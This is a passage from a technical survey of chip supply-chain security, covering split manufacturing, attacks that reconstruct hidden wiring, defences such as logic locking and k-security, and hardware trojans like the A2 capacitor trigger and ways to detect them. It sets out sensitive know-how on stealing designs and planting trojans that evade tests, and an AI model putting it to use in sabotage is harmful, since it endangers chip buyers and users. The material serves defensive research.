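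This failure is consistent with the earlier successes, since the Sandia chip was difficult to make, with metal covering more than 68 per cent of its circuit area, and the engineers found causes they could address. But it shows that we can infer little about manufacturing in quantity from the survey's figure of almost no faults. The successful chips were research prototypes, and Perez and Pagliarini themselves point out that nobody can measure the yield of mass-produced split chips, because none exist. *LLE*, a later paper proposing a different defence, attributes poor yield to the difficulty of aligning the two halves, whereas the trouble at Sandia came from damage and contamination.

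### Why manufacturers did not take it up

A working group of the National Defense Industrial Association (NDIA), a US defence industry body, reviewed how a buyer might safely use commercial foundries. Its report, *New Methods to Instill Trust in Commercial Semiconductor Fabrication* (2017), distinguishes two uses of split fabrication. The group thought the method might give customers some specialised technical options if both foundries were accredited. But it saw "no visible near-term likelihood" of adoption with an untrusted first foundry, the case the method was invented for. An engineer from Sandia chaired the subcommittee on split fabrication, so the group included someone familiar with IARPA's work.

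The group mainly argued that each new pairing of foundries amounts to a new manufacturing process. The materials must stick together and survive heating and cooling, and the masks must align. Someone also has to test and approve the design software and ready-made circuit blocks for that pairing. The group cited an estimate that the industry spends about $500 million a year developing circuit blocks for one foundry company, TSMC of Taiwan. Few buyers of split chips could justify spending even a fraction of that, since the military orders that might need them are small.

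Ready-made blocks are a particular problem because many use layers on both sides of the cut. A cut after M3, for example, splits a typical memory block, so someone has to redesign it. The chip designer may be unable to do this, because some suppliers provide only an outline of the block and leave the foundry to insert the real layout. Perez and Pagliarini thought it inconceivable that suppliers would offer split versions any time soon.

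The foundries also had little reason to cooperate. They compete on the quality of their processes, and split manufacturing would require them, including the untrusted one, to license some of their most sensitive information to a competitor. The Common Platform, an alliance of IBM, Samsung and GlobalFoundries, might have helped, but it had broken up.

Splitting production between two foundries also makes it harder to decide who pays for bad wafers. In the Sandia case, the first foundry's film was too thin to withstand the second foundry's rough treatment, so each could reasonably have blamed the other. A foundry that makes the whole chip can't shift blame this way, but a buyer of split chips would need a contract that assigned responsibility for faults arising between the two foundries.

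The two foundries in IARPA's demonstration also came under one owner. GlobalFoundries, which already owned the untrusted foundry in Singapore, bought IBM's chip plants, including the trusted one in Burlington. A buyer who relied on the two companies staying separate would have lost that protection.

The program did not change what the military could buy. In March 2016, nearly five years after the program began, a senior Air Force official told a workshop that there were "no current alternatives" to the trusted foundry model, according to the National Academies' *Optimizing the Air Force Acquisition Strategy of Secure and Reliable Electronic Components* (2016). Five years later, Patnaik and colleagues wrote that acceptance of split manufacturing still lagged expectations because of worries about cost and yield. There is no public record since then of anyone using split manufacturing with an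 untrusted first foundry to make production chips. A classified program might have done so, but it would have faced the same difficulty finding two willing foundries.

### Separate chips in one package

A buyer can also divide the design into two or more complete chips, order them from different foundries and have a trusted plant join them in one package. The NDIA group calls this functional disaggregation. An accredited foundry using an older process might make the chip that holds the secrets, while a commercial foundry makes the one that must run fastest. Neither foundry has to accept another company's half-finished wafers or reveal its process, and each can test its own chip before assembly. If a chip is faulty, it is much easier to tell who should replace it.

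The group expected this approach to "have merit for many developments" and rated it much more favorably than split fabrication. Developing several chips and a package costs more than developing a single chip. Signals that would otherwise stay inside one chip have to cross between chips, which can slow the system down and gives an attacker new places to eavesdrop or interfere. Splitting may not be workable for designs that need the very highest performance or the smallest size. The commercial foundry also has the full layout of the chip it makes, so it can still add a trojan to that chip.

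The group suggested that a buyer could sometimes do without a trusted foundry for the chips by dividing a sensitive design among several chips so that no single one reveals it. The chips would have to come from different foundries, and the design would stay secret only as long as those foundries did not compare what they had been asked to make.

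## Does hiding the upper wiring stop the first foundry from copying or sabotaging the chip?

To copy the chip, the first foundry has to work out which of the open ends in its top wiring layer should connect to each other. *TetrisLock* (2025), which proposes a similar split for compiling quantum circuits, gives the main security goal of split manufacturing as preventing any foundry from inferring the part of the design it cannot see. Manufacturers did not adopt split manufacturing, but researchers have been attacking it on test designs since at least 2013.

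Suppose the upper layers join 20 gate outputs to 20 gate inputs, one to one. There are 20!, or about 2.4 × 10¹⁸, ways to do this, and a computer that tried a billion a second would need about 77 years to try them all. Real chips hide far more than 20 wires. But the foundry doesn't have to guess blindly, because layout software puts connected gates close together to save wire and power and to reduce signal delay. In superblue1, a test circuit with about 850,000 gates, half of the connected gates are less than 3 micrometres apart (Patnaik, Ashraf and colleagues, *Raise Your Game for Split Manufacturing*, 2018).

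### Guessing the missing wires

Rajendran, Sinanoglu and Karri (2013), in *Is Split Manufacturing Secure?*, used the closeness of connected parts to reconstruct the hidden wiring, and called the method a proximity attack. In a toy example, outputs A and B are at (0, 0) and (0, 10), and inputs C and D are at (2, 1) and (2, 9), measured in micrometres. Either A feeds C and B feeds D, or A feeds D and B feeds C. Wires on a chip run horizontally and vertically, so the first arrangement needs 3 + 3 = 6 micrometres of wire and the second needs 11 + 11 = 22. The attacker guesses the first, because the software would probably have placed A and D closer together if A fed D.

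For a whole chip, the attack goes as follows:

1. Work out the gates and the visible wires from the layout. This is easy for a foundry, which usually wrote the process design kit and may have supplied the gate library too.
2. Take an input with no visible source and list the outputs that could feed it.
3. Cross out any output that would create a loop, in which a gate's output feeds back into its own input. Designers rarely use such loops, and the exceptions are easy to recognise.
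4. Connect the input to the nearest output still on the list, and move on to the next input.

The attack also assumes that an output feeds only one input in each block of the design, which shortens the search. With 20 outputs and 20 inputs, this assumption leaves 20! possibilities, compared with 2⁴⁰⁰, or about 2.6 × 10¹²⁰, if each output could feed any number of inputs.

Rajendran and colleagues recovered 96 per cent of the missing connections on average. Their circuits came from ISCAS-85, a collection published in 1985 for research on chip testing, and the largest had 3,513 gates. They divided each circuit into blocks and hid only the wires that connected the blocks to each other or to the outside of the circuit. Many modern designs no longer have such blocks when layout software processes them.

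The attack can go wrong because it matches one input at a time. Suppose outputs A and B lie at 0 and 5 on a line, and inputs C and D lie at 4 and 12. If the attacker starts with C, the nearest output is B, 1 unit away. The attacker must then match D to A, 12 units away, for a total distance of 13. Joining A to C and B to D would have totaled only 4 + 7 = 11.

Wang and colleagues avoided this mistake by choosing all the connections together. Their attack, described in Perez and Pagliarini's survey of split manufacturing, treats the possible connections as routes in a network, gives each a penalty, and finds the way to join everything with the lowest total penalty (a standard problem called minimum-cost flow). It also uses three other clues: a gate can drive only a limited electrical load, an unfinished wire tends to point towards its destination, and a signal must arrive in time for the chip's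 clock. On c7552, the 3,513-gate circuit, this attack recovered 93 per cent of the missing connections without relying on blocks, compared with 42 per cent for the original attack.

Other researchers tried to shortlist possible partners for each open end. Magaña and colleagues searched the area around each end, using the positions of the gates, the visible wires or both. Zhang and colleagues trained a machine-learning model on matching and non-matching pairs of open ends. On superblue1, cut after M6, the model's shortlist included the true partner 83 per cent of the time, compared with 33 per cent for an earlier method. But when the model had to pick one partner, it was right only about 2 per cent of the time.

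Narrowing each missing wire to a few candidates can still leave a huge number of possible designs. Patnaik and colleagues give the example of 500 missing wires with an average of 1.4 candidates each. Even if the correct candidate is always on the list, 1.4⁵⁰⁰ combinations remain, or about 10⁷³.

Another limitation was that the model needed complete layouts to learn from. Perez and Pagliarini think this could rule out the attack for someone who has only the lower layers. A large foundry shouldn't have this problem, since its ordinary customers send it complete layouts all the time.

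### Why the published results disagree

The table shows some of the results that Perez and Pagliarini collected.

| Attack | Circuit | Gates | Cut after | Missing connections recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest output | c17 | 6 | Not stated | 100% |
| Nearest output | c7552 | 3,513 | Not stated | 94% |
| Network flow | c7552 | 3,513 | Not stated | 93% |
| Network flow | b18 | 94,249 | Not stated | 17% |
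| Search by gate position | superblue1 | 847,000 | M2 | 5.5% |
| Machine learning | superblue1 | 847,000 | M4 | 2.6% |
| Machine learning | superblue1 | 847,000 | M6 | 1.9–2.1% |
| Comparison with a working chip | b18 | 94,249 | Not stated | Equivalent circuit |

Much of the spread comes from differences in circuit size. A circuit with more gates has more open ends, and each end has more nearby ends it could be wrongly matched with. The 1985 circuits are tiny by modern standards, so a chip buyer can learn very little from the 96 per cent average.

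A higher cut also makes the missing connections easier to recover, because the attacker sees more of each hidden wire. In c7552, the network-flow attack recovered only 13 per cent of them when the cut came after M1, but 98 per cent when Patnaik and colleagues averaged the results for cuts after M3, M4 and M5. A higher cut also leaves fewer connections missing, so the percentage covers less of the design. Cutting superblue1 after M8 leaves only 1.2 per cent as many open ends as cutting it after M2, so an attacker who did badly on those few wires would still have nearly the whole design.

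Studies also differ in what they assume the attacker has. In a book chapter, Garg and Rajendran distinguish a weak attacker, who has only the first foundry's share of the layout, from a strong one, who also has the complete netlist. The strong attacker doesn't need to steal the design, but wants to find where its parts are in the layout in order to sabotage it. Magaña and colleagues assumed a strong attacker. Perez and Pagliarini find this assumption hard to justify for a thief, because someone with the netlist could lay out a new chip.

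Chen and colleagues instead gave their attacker a working chip. They replaced the hidden wires with switches and used a logic solver to find settings that made the circuit behave like the real one. This recovered an equivalent circuit for every design they tried, without any clues from the layout. Only seven of the recovered circuits had exactly the original wiring, but an equivalent circuit is enough to copy what the chip does. The attack is a serious threat to products on general sale and a weaker one to military chips, which a foundry cannot buy, although an enemy might capture one.

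A high recovery rate can also make theft look easier than it is. With 98 per cent of the missing connections in c7552 restored, the copy still produced at least one wrong output bit for about 70 per cent of the test inputs. A pirate could not sell that chip, but a competitor could learn a great deal from its design. Designs also contain repeated blocks, so an attacker who correctly reconstructs one may be able to reconstruct the others. Memory is so regular that pattern-recognition software can identify its parts. Researchers haven't agreed on how much a partly recovered netlist is worth.

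For a large chip cut at a low metal layer, published attacks fall far short of producing a working copy. But these attacks date from 2013 to 2019, and machine learning has improved greatly since, so their results are best read as a minimum for what a capable foundry could recover today.

### Removing the clues

Rajendran and colleagues proposed a defence along with their attack. The designer swaps the positions of some connection points so that the nearest partner is the wrong one. They aimed to make half of the output bits wrong in the attacker's copy. Half is the most confusing result, because the attacker could reverse every bit if all of them were wrong. Reaching that target on c7552 took 49 swaps, but their attack still recovered 91 per cent of the connections.

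Moving the gates has a similar weakness. Sengupta, Patnaik and colleagues (2017), in *Rethinking Split Manufacturing*, measured how much the distances between gates give away:

I(X; D) = H[X] − H[X | D]

Here X is 1 if two gates are connected and 0 if they are not, and D is the distance between them. H[X] is the attacker's uncertainty about X before looking at the distances, and H[X | D] is the uncertainty that remains afterwards. If distance is unrelated to connection, the two are equal and the leak is zero. As the team shuffled more of the gates in c7552, the network-flow attack's success fell roughly in line with the leak.

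Shuffling every gate nearly removes the leak, but it makes the wires much longer and can add up to 600 per cent to some of the layout overheads. Sengupta and colleagues therefore grouped gates that had few or no direct connections to each other, and kept each group in its own area. This added much less overhead, and reduced the attack's success by a factor of 5.27 for a cut after M1 but only 1.73 for a cut after M3. With higher cuts, attackers recovered more than half of the connections even from fully shuffled layouts, because the lower wires still lead from one connected gate towards the other, however far apart they are.

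Designers can also reroute those wires. In a comparison by Patnaik and colleagues, the network-flow attack recovered 94 per cent of the missing connections from unprotected ISCAS-85 circuits and 92 per cent when an earlier defence had moved selected gates. One rerouting method reduced recovery to 72 per cent and a later one to 21 per cent. On the larger b18 circuit, a version of the later method reduced recovery from 12 to 3 per cent while adding less than 5 per cent to the wire length.

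Wire lifting moves connections out of the first foundry's layers. This lets a designer split the chip at a higher layer, which suits an older second foundry, and still hide many connections. Lifting wires at random works poorly, because the gates stay where they were and the gaps between open ends remain short. Patnaik and colleagues started with outputs that feed several gates, since one wrong guess there causes errors in many places. They placed the open ends far apart, and gave short wires a decoy source as well as the real one. The network-flow attack then recovered none of the protected connections in the ISCAS-85 circuits. For c7552, one of these circuits, the defence increased area by 17 per cent and power by 9 per cent.

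In *Raise Your Game*, the group went further and sent the first foundry the layout of a faulty circuit. They swapped connections in the netlist until almost any input gave a wrong answer, then had the software lay out the result, so every clue in the lower layers pointed to the wrong circuit. Special cells in the upper layers restored the correct connections. In superblue1, the median distance between gates that were really connected rose from 3 to 48 micrometres.

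The network-flow attack again recovered none of the swapped connections, and this time the defence increased power by an average of 3.5 per cent and delay by 2.7 per cent on the large circuits. But the attack was designed for layouts that had not been altered to mislead an attacker, so this is a fairly easy test of the defence. An attacker who knew about the defence could look for logic that no sensible designer would have written. The researchers acknowledge this possibility and leave it as an open problem.

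### Locking the lower layers

In *A New Paradigm in Split Manufacturing*, Sengupta, Nabeel and colleagues (2019) adapted logic locking to create a defence that was not tailored to one particular attack. A locked chip normally stores its secret key in protected memory, but in their design the upper wiring supplies the key.

In the simplest version, the designer adds XOR gates, each of which reverses its signal if its key bit is 1. The key bits come from small cells that always output 0 or always output 1. The designer scatters these cells at random and runs their wires entirely through the upper layers. The first foundry can see the XOR gates and the constant cells, but it can't see which cell feeds which gate. The distance between them doesn't reveal this, and neither do the other four clues that the network-flow attack uses.

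The team tested a 128-bit key on circuits with tens of thousands of gates. An improved network-flow attack got 51 per cent of the key bits right with a cut after M4 and 54 per cent after M6, which is about as good as random guessing. It recovered 15 and 32 per cent of the ordinary connections, respectively. If an attacker has to guess every bit at random, the chance of getting the whole key right is 1 in 2¹²⁸, or about 3 × 10⁻³⁹. Power use rose by 15 to 20 per cent and delay by about 6 per cent. The chips became smaller because the team had also replaced some of the original logic with the key circuit.

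A longer version of the paper, *A New Paradigm in Split Manufacturing* (2022), reports a simpler lock with an 80-bit key, which added about 4 per cent to the chip's area and 5 to 6 per cent to its power, with almost no effect on speed. The paper also proposes supplying the key through the chip's package. One foundry could then make the whole chip, and a trusted packaging plant would set the key by connecting 80 extra contacts to fixed voltages. This approach, which the researchers call "poor man's split manufacturing", avoids the difficult handover of half-finished wafers.

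Both papers offer a mathematical proof, but it covers only attacks that use the five known clues and assumes that the foundry never gets a working chip to compare with its guesses. The later paper also acknowledges that a foundry could alter the masks to tamper with or disable the lock. Inspectors might notice the change, but the proof doesn't guarantee that they will.

The lock also hides less of the design than the number of possible keys suggests. With the package version, the foundry sees every gate and wire on the chip and lacks only 80 bits. Lacking them could stop it from selling working copies, but it would still have nearly everything it needed to study the design or find a place for a trojan.

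### Why sabotage is easier than theft

Most of these defences aim to prevent theft. *Raise Your Game* leaves trojans to future work, and in the locking papers an attack succeeds only if it recovers the whole circuit. A saboteur may need far less. Suppose an attack has a 94 per cent chance of getting each missing connection right, independently of the others. A thief who needs 100 connections has a 0.94¹⁰⁰ chance of getting them all, or about 0.2 per cent. A saboteur who needs two particular connections has a 0.94² chance, or 88 per cent. If the rate is only 17 per cent, as for b18, the thief has no realistic chance, but a saboteur who needs one connection still has about one chance in six.

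Shortlists are also more useful to a saboteur than to a thief, because a saboteur can tamper with every candidate on the one list that matters, while a thief has to choose correctly from every list. When Patnaik and colleagues ran Magaña's attack on superblue1, the lists averaged between 5 and 23 candidates, depending on how wide an area the attack searched.

Imeson, Emtenan and colleagues (2013), in *Securing Computer Hardware Using 3D Integrated Circuit (IC) Technology and Split Manufacturing*, designed a defence specifically against sabotage. They assumed the attacker already had the complete netlist. The attacker might know, for example, that a particular AND gate protects the chip's memory, but would still have to find that gate among all the AND gates on the wafer.

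Their measure of protection is called k-security. A gate is k-secure if at least k − 1 other gates look the same to the first foundry, so any of the k could be the target. If all k are equally likely, a single guess succeeds with probability at most 1/k.

For example, a netlist might have four AND gates, where the target feeds an XOR gate and the other three feed OR gates. If these connections are visible, the attacker can identify the target, so k = 1. If the designer lifts all four output wires into the hidden layers, and the inputs don't distinguish the gates, then k = 4 and a single guess has a 25 per cent chance of being right.

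High values of k add a lot of wiring and delay. In c432, one of the small ISCAS-85 circuits, lifting every wire raised k from 1 to 48 but made the wiring 477 per cent longer. Sengupta and colleagues put the added delay from lifting at about 200 per cent. Li and colleagues later combined lifting with dummy gates and wires. To reach k = 25, they needed about 60 per cent more area and 300 per cent more wire, and a saboteur would still have a 4 per cent chance of picking the right gate with one guess.

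The 1/k limit holds only if the candidates are equally likely to be the target. Two gates may have identical visible connections, but one may sit much closer to the parts of the circuit that the target should connect to. The designer therefore has to place the gates so that their positions don't reveal the target. Perez and Pagliarini point out that Imeson and colleagues did not test their layouts with a proximity attack. They also question the assumption that the attacker has stolen only the netlist, since a thief inside the design company might have taken the full layout. The saboteur would then know exactly where the target was, and k would be 1.

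### Altering every candidate

A saboteur can alter more than one candidate. Altering m of the k candidates hits the target with probability m/k, so altering all of them is certain to hit it.

Attacking all 48 candidates need not take much room, because they can share a trigger. A 64-bit trigger has 63 AND gates and each candidate needs one XOR gate, so the total is about 111 gates, compared with 64 for attacking one candidate. But the trigger would invert all 48 signals at once, so a saboteur who wanted to open protected memory might well crash the processor at the same time.

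The saboteur could solve that problem by giving each candidate its own trigger, then trying the 48 secret numbers in turn on a chip in use until one opened the memory. The triggers would take about 48 × 64 = 3,072 gates, which are harder to fit into the gaps in a layout than a single trigger and easier for an inspector to find. They would also have to monitor suitable wires, which the designer may have hidden as well. So k-security can make a precise attack larger and riskier, even though it can't limit the chance of success to 1/k.

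Hiding the upper wiring does very little against a saboteur who only wants the chip to fail. Reversing 48 signals at once is an excellent payload for that purpose, and tampering with a few randomly chosen gates might work just as well. A simple counter could delay the failure until long after the factory's tests. The foundry could also weaken transistors across the chip so that they wear out early, which requires no knowledge of the wiring.

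A low cut does make it harder for the first foundry to add a trojan, because the foundry has to connect any extra gates using only the layers it makes. With a cut after M1, it has just one. The designer can also leave less room for extra gates. Xiao and colleagues filled the gaps with working cells connected into a separate circuit, which the owner can later run to check that the chip is genuine. They added 158 cells to a circuit of 1,559 gates, and 2,090 to one of 49,517. Neither measure stops the foundry from weakening the design's own transistors.

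### What the second foundry can do

According to *Raise Your Game*, split manufacturing assumes that each manufacturer has only its own part of the design and that the manufacturers do not collude. The first assumption is weak in the usual arrangement because the second foundry receives both the files for the upper layers and wafers that already contain the lower layers. It could take a wafer apart and recover the complete design without guessing any connections.

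The second foundry would have trouble overproducing the chip, because it needs a wafer from the first foundry for every batch. The first foundry has the same difficulty, because its surplus wafers lack the upper wiring. Each foundry therefore limits how many chips the other can make, which is an advantage over giving the whole job to one manufacturer.

This balance does not hold for sabotage. The second foundry cannot add transistors, but it controls the connections between them. It could cut a wire, hold a security signal at a fixed value or route secret data to an outside contact. Designers often include spare gates for late corrections, and a saboteur could connect these to make a trigger for an attack. If the designer has locked the lower layers, the second foundry has the key. All the defences against the first foundry rely on secrets in the upper wiring, so the more effective they are,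 the more the buyer depends on whoever makes that wiring.

Yang and colleagues tried to do without this trust by proposing a method for two untrusted foundries with equally advanced technology. It uses a transistor with contacts above and below, so that each foundry can add wiring on a different side. On two small test circuits, the method reduced the share of hidden connections recovered from 40 to 0 per cent in one and from 30 to 1.5 per cent in the other. Yang and colleagues argued that the second foundry could not insert a trojan because it had no control over the transistors, and that the buyer would detect one inserted by the first. But ordinary foundries do not make this kind of transistor, and the method fails if the two foundries share information.

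Two foundries could also make their parts separately and have someone else join them. Rajendran and colleagues describe a version of this. Neither foundry would then need to handle the other's wafers, but the company that joined the parts would have both. Similarly, if the key is supplied through the package, the packaging plant learns it.

A single buyer can still gain from moving trust this way, because an older foundry or a packaging plant is easier to control than an advanced foundry. The saving may be smaller than it sounds. For a 45 nm chip, *A New Paradigm in Split Manufacturing* puts the cost of a suitable second foundry at $1.4 billion for a cut after M3 and $1.3 billion after M6. A packaging plant can cost as little as $50 million. The US government already had an accredited plant in Burlington to finish its wafers, so it could use a foreign foundry for the transistors and have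 people it had vetted add the upper wiring. Two rivals building a chip together would have no such plant unless they agreed on who should run it.

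## What can electrical tests find in a finished chip?

A buyer who can't stop a foundry from adding a trojan may still be able to find it afterwards. Ordinary factory tests check for accidental defects, so researchers have designed other tests for trojans. Some feed the chip inputs that might set off a trojan's trigger, then check the outputs. Others measure side channels, which are physical by-products of computation such as power use, timing and electromagnetic emissions, for signs of extra circuitry. Neither approach damages the chip, so a buyer could in principle test every chip in a delivery.

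### Choosing inputs that might set off a trigger

An obvious way to build a well-hidden trigger is to combine several nets that rarely take a particular value. MERO, a method that Chakraborty and colleagues published in 2009, looks for triggers of this kind:

1. Simulate the designer's netlist with many random inputs, and list the rare nets, meaning those that seldom take one of their two values.
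2. Start with random test inputs and flip individual bits, keeping the changes that bring more rare nets to their rare values.
3. Continue until the inputs have brought every rare net to its rare value at least K times.
4. Feed these inputs to the finished chip and compare its outputs with those the netlist predicts.

MERO can't know which nets the saboteur combined, so it relies on repetition. Suppose the trigger needs q rare nets to take their rare values at the same moment, and each does so independently with probability p. Whenever one of them does, the other q − 1 join it with probability p^(q−1). Over K repetitions, the chance of setting off the trigger at least once is:

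1 − (1 − p^(q−1))^K

With four nets, p = 0.1 and K = 1,000, the chance is 63 per cent. If p is 0.0001, the chance falls to about one in a billion. Both values of p are realistic, since *ATTRITION* set the threshold for a rare net at 0.1 in small benchmark circuits and 0.0001 in the mor1kx processor.

The nets in a real circuit affect each other, and later methods use this. TARMAC (2021) works out which rare nets a single input could set to their rare values at the same time, then searches for inputs that do so. Such tests raise few false alarms, because a chip that gives a wrong output is faulty whatever the reason. But like ordinary tests, they will miss a trojan such as the Tallinn one, which leaves every output correct.

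The tester also has to keep the inputs secret. Many chips test themselves when switched on. They run a fixed series of inputs and compress all the outputs into a short signature, typically 32 bits long. A faulty circuit has about a 1 in 2³² chance of producing the correct signature by accident. Dubrova, Näslund and colleagues (2015) explain in *Two Countermeasures Against Hardware Trojans Exploiting Non-Zero Aliasing Probability of BIST* that a saboteur who knows the inputs can simulate different versions of a trojan until one produces the correct signature. This takes a few billion attempts, which is feasible.

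In *Stealthy Dopant-Level Hardware Trojans*, Becker, Regazzoni and colleagues had used this weakness to sabotage a random number generator by changing the chemical make-up of a few transistors. An attacker would need to search only 2³² possible numbers instead of 2¹²⁸, yet the generator still passed its self-test and the standard tests of randomness. Dubrova and colleagues proposed that the buyer program a key into the chip after manufacture to determine the test inputs. Rivals building a chip together would find it harder to keep a test secret, because any saboteur among them would know the inputs they had agreed on in advance. Each party would therefore need to run some tests of its own.

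### Comparing a chip with a clean one

A trojan uses some power even when nobody has triggered it. Its transistors leak current, and the gates that detect the trigger can switch when their inputs change. A buyer can therefore look for a trojan without knowing how to trigger it, but needs to compare the chip with a golden reference, which is a chip, design or model that the buyer knows is clean.

In 2007, Agrawal and colleagues proposed a method called fingerprinting. The buyer measures a few chips while they run a series of tests, then takes those chips apart to confirm that they are clean. The measurements from these chips form the fingerprint, and the buyer checks statistically whether the remaining chips match it.

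The researchers tested the idea on simulated power readings, under conditions listed in *HOST Hardware Trojans III* (2017), a set of University of New Mexico lecture slides. The circuits performed AES and RSA encryption, and the trojans ranged from 10 per cent of the circuit's size down to 0.01 per cent. Some trojans counted clock ticks, and others checked for a particular value. The simulations also included manufacturing variation of ±2, ±5 or ±7.5 per cent, because no two real chips are exactly alike.

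This variation can easily hide a small trojan. Suppose clean chips use between 95 and 105 milliwatts. A trojan that adds 10 milliwatts will usually stand out, but one that adds 0.01 milliwatts changes the total by a thousandth of the range between clean chips. Repeating the measurement averages out the instrument's noise but doesn't help much, because a chip with unusually leaky transistors will be leaky every time.

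Agrawal and colleagues got around this by looking for patterns in the readings. If every clean chip used twice as much power at one moment as at the next, one chip might use 100 and 50 units and another 104 and 52. A trojan that added 0.1 units to the first chip's second reading would give 100 and 50.1, an ordinary total but an unusual ratio. Real chips vary less regularly, so the researchers used a statistical technique to find the combinations of readings that best distinguished trojans from normal variation. They could then detect trojans between a thousandth and a ten-thousandth of the size of the main circuit.

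That was a good result for a small circuit, but a ten-thousandth of a chip with 20 billion transistors is 2 million transistors. Hamilton told Congress that a saboteur might need only a thousand transistors. Agrawal and colleagues acknowledged that finding smaller trojans in chips with tens or hundreds of millions of transistors would require companies to design chips differently.

One such change is to measure a smaller area of the chip at a time. UNM's slides describe an experiment by Aarestad and colleagues on 45 chips that IBM made at 65 nm. The team imitated trojans by using built-in transistors to draw an extra 8 to 62 microamps at nine locations, and measured the current at four points on each chip. They detected more of the imitation trojans when they compared the four readings in pairs and corrected for differences in wiring resistance.

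Timing can also reveal a trojan, because extra gates slow down the signals they are attached to. Jin and Makris simulated 10,432 signal delays in a circuit for DES, an older encryption method, and used them to map the range that clean chips could produce. Their trojans occupied at least 0.13 per cent of the circuit, which is again very large by the standards of a modern processor.

A saboteur can also make a dormant trojan harder to detect. Jin and Sullivan, in *Real-Time Trust Evaluation in Integrated Circuits*, designed one that used power gating, which cuts the supply to idle parts of a chip, and showed that it could escape fingerprinting while dormant. Nguyen, Cheng and colleagues (2019), in *Creating a Backscattering Side Channel to Enable Detection of Dormant Hardware Trojans*, instead sent a signal towards the chip and analysed the reflection, which varies with the electrical impedance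 of the circuits inside.

### Where the golden reference comes from

Taking a chip apart destroys it, so the buyer has to finish the electrical measurements first. If the inspection then misses a trojan, the trojan becomes part of the fingerprint, and chips with the same trojan will match it. The electrical test therefore depends on a reliable physical inspection.

Fingerprinting is most useful when the foundry has sabotaged only some of the chips. If every chip contains the same trojan, a good inspection will find it without fingerprinting. But if one chip in a hundred contains a trojan, an inspector who takes ten apart has about a 90 per cent chance of seeing only clean ones. The buyer can then use those ten as the golden reference for testing the rest.

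There are several ways to do without a golden chip, but each has a gap:

- **Simulate the design.** Ismari and colleagues, whose work also appears in UNM's slides, compared signal delays from a simulation with the average from many real chips. Random variation mostly cancels out in the average, while a trojan in every chip does not. A trojan in only a few chips would be diluted.
- **Compare the chips with each other.** This can reveal a few sabotaged chips among many clean ones, but not a trojan that they all share.
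- **Compare a chip with itself at different times.** The tester has to wake the trojan during one of the measurements, which brings back the problem of finding the trigger.

A buyer of ordinary commercial chips can't simulate the design, because the seller keeps the netlist secret. Partners in a joint project could share the netlist. Each could also choose its own sample from the same production run and take it apart, so neither would have to accept a golden chip from the other.

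### A trojan built around a capacitor

In *A2*, Yang, Hicks and colleagues (2016) designed a trojan to escape both kinds of test. They added it to the finished layout of the OR1200, an open-source processor, and had the chip made at 65 nm.

Trojans often use a counter as a trigger, so that they activate only after an unlikely event has happened many times. An ordinary digital counter can take hundreds of gates. A2 instead uses a capacitor, a component that stores electric charge. Each time a chosen wire changes value, a little charge flows into the capacitor, and the charge leaks away between changes. Ordinary programs seldom change that wire's value, so the capacitor stays nearly empty. An attacker's program can change it rapidly until the capacitor fills, and the trojan then gives that program full control of the processor.

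The trigger measures 6.4 by 2 micrometres, about 0.0006 per cent of the chip's 2.1 square millimetres. This is far below the 0.01 per cent limit that Yang and colleagues give for fingerprinting. A digital version they designed for comparison needed 91 cells and about 30 times the area.

The A2 attack worked on all ten chips the team tested, at six temperatures from −25 to 100 °C. Five ordinary programs, chosen to exercise different parts of the processor, never triggered it. In simulations, the trigger used at most half a microwatt, while the measured power of the whole chip varied by 3 microwatts in either direction when it ran the same program. The trojan delayed the wire it was attached to by about a picosecond, or 0.03 per cent of a clock cycle. These figures make it very plausible that A2 would escape side-channel tests, but the team did not run published detectors on its chips.

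Chip simulation software also has trouble detecting A2. Digital simulation treats every wire as a 0 or a 1 and ignores the charge building up in between. Simulating the charge in an entire processor for thousands of clock cycles would be impractically slow.

Yang and colleagues thought split manufacturing might stop A2 if the cut came after M1, but they considered this too difficult and expensive. They preferred to have trusted circuits monitor the processor while it runs and react when it violates its specification. In *Designing and Defending Novel Ultra-stealthy and Controllable Design-time Analog-domain Hardware Trojans*, Hicks later proposed monitoring for analog changes directly. The chip would contain ring oscillators, which are loops of gates that switch continuously, and a digital circuit would look for unexpected changes in their speed. But if the untrusted foundry makes the monitor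 as well as the processor, it can tamper with both.

### Why benchmark scores are too flattering

Papers on trojan detection often report success rates above 90 per cent. Many of these rates come from experiments with randomly chosen trigger nets, whereas a real saboteur would choose nets that a test is likely to miss. In *ATTRITION*, a team at Texas A&M University trained a program to choose such nets by reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards and penalties. It picked rare nets one at a time and earned a reward for a combination that some input could set off but most would not. It had access to the design, but not to the defender's test inputs.

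The team simulated 100 random trojans and 100 of the program's trojans in each of eight circuits. Every trigger combined four rare nets. The table shows the average share of trojans that each test detected.

| Test | Random trojans | Adaptive trojans |
|---|---|---|
| MERO | 20% | 10% |
| TARMAC | 86% | 25% |
| All the logic tests together | 86% | 36% |
| MaxSense (side channel) | 55% | 17% |

MERO originally scored 93.5 per cent. In this study, it caught 99 per cent of random trojans in one small circuit but none in three of the four largest. The team had to write its own versions of most of the detectors and limited the number of test inputs, so the exact figures may understate how well some detectors work.

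MaxSense chooses inputs that should make a trojan switch while keeping the rest of the chip quiet. It scores each test by how much the trojan changes the amount of switching:

sensitivity = |switching in suspect chip − switching in clean chip| ÷ switching in clean chip

If a trojan adds 30 switching gates to 200 others, the sensitivity is 15 per cent, but it falls to 0.15 per cent if 20,000 others are switching. *ATTRITION* counted a trojan as detected if the sensitivity was above 10 per cent. By this standard, MaxSense detected at most 1 per cent of even the random trojans in the two processors, so its average of 55 per cent came almost entirely from other circuits.

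Reinforcement learning helped the attackers but was not essential. A simpler program that drew trigger combinations and discarded those that tests seemed likely to activate still got about half its trojans past TARMAC. With wider triggers of up to ten nets, TARMAC detected none of the adaptive trojans in the three largest designs.

A blind test would better show how a detector performs in practice. One group would plant trojans in some of the chips, and another would try to find them without knowing how many there were or how they worked. The sample would have to include clean chips, because otherwise a detector that rejected every chip would get a perfect score. DARPA's TRUST in Integrated Circuits program, which began in 2007, used separate teams to plant trojans and to look for them. Its results seem to have had little influence on the open literature. In 2022 *ATTRITION* still reported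 no known concerted effort to evaluate these detectors systematically.

### Trojans that are already in the design

The tests described so far rely on the designer's netlist being clean. If a purchased circuit block already contains a trojan, the finished chips' outputs will match the netlist, and their power use will match that of a golden chip with the same block.

*Third-Party Hardware IP Assurance against Trojans through Supervised Learning and Post-processing* (Gaikwad, Cruz and colleagues, 2021) points out that the buyer of a circuit block usually has only a general specification to compare it with. The supplier also decides what counts as normal power use and timing. It has room for a large trojan with a complicated trigger, while a foundry has to fit one into the gaps in someone else's layout. But the buyer can read the design and use software to search it for suspicious nets.

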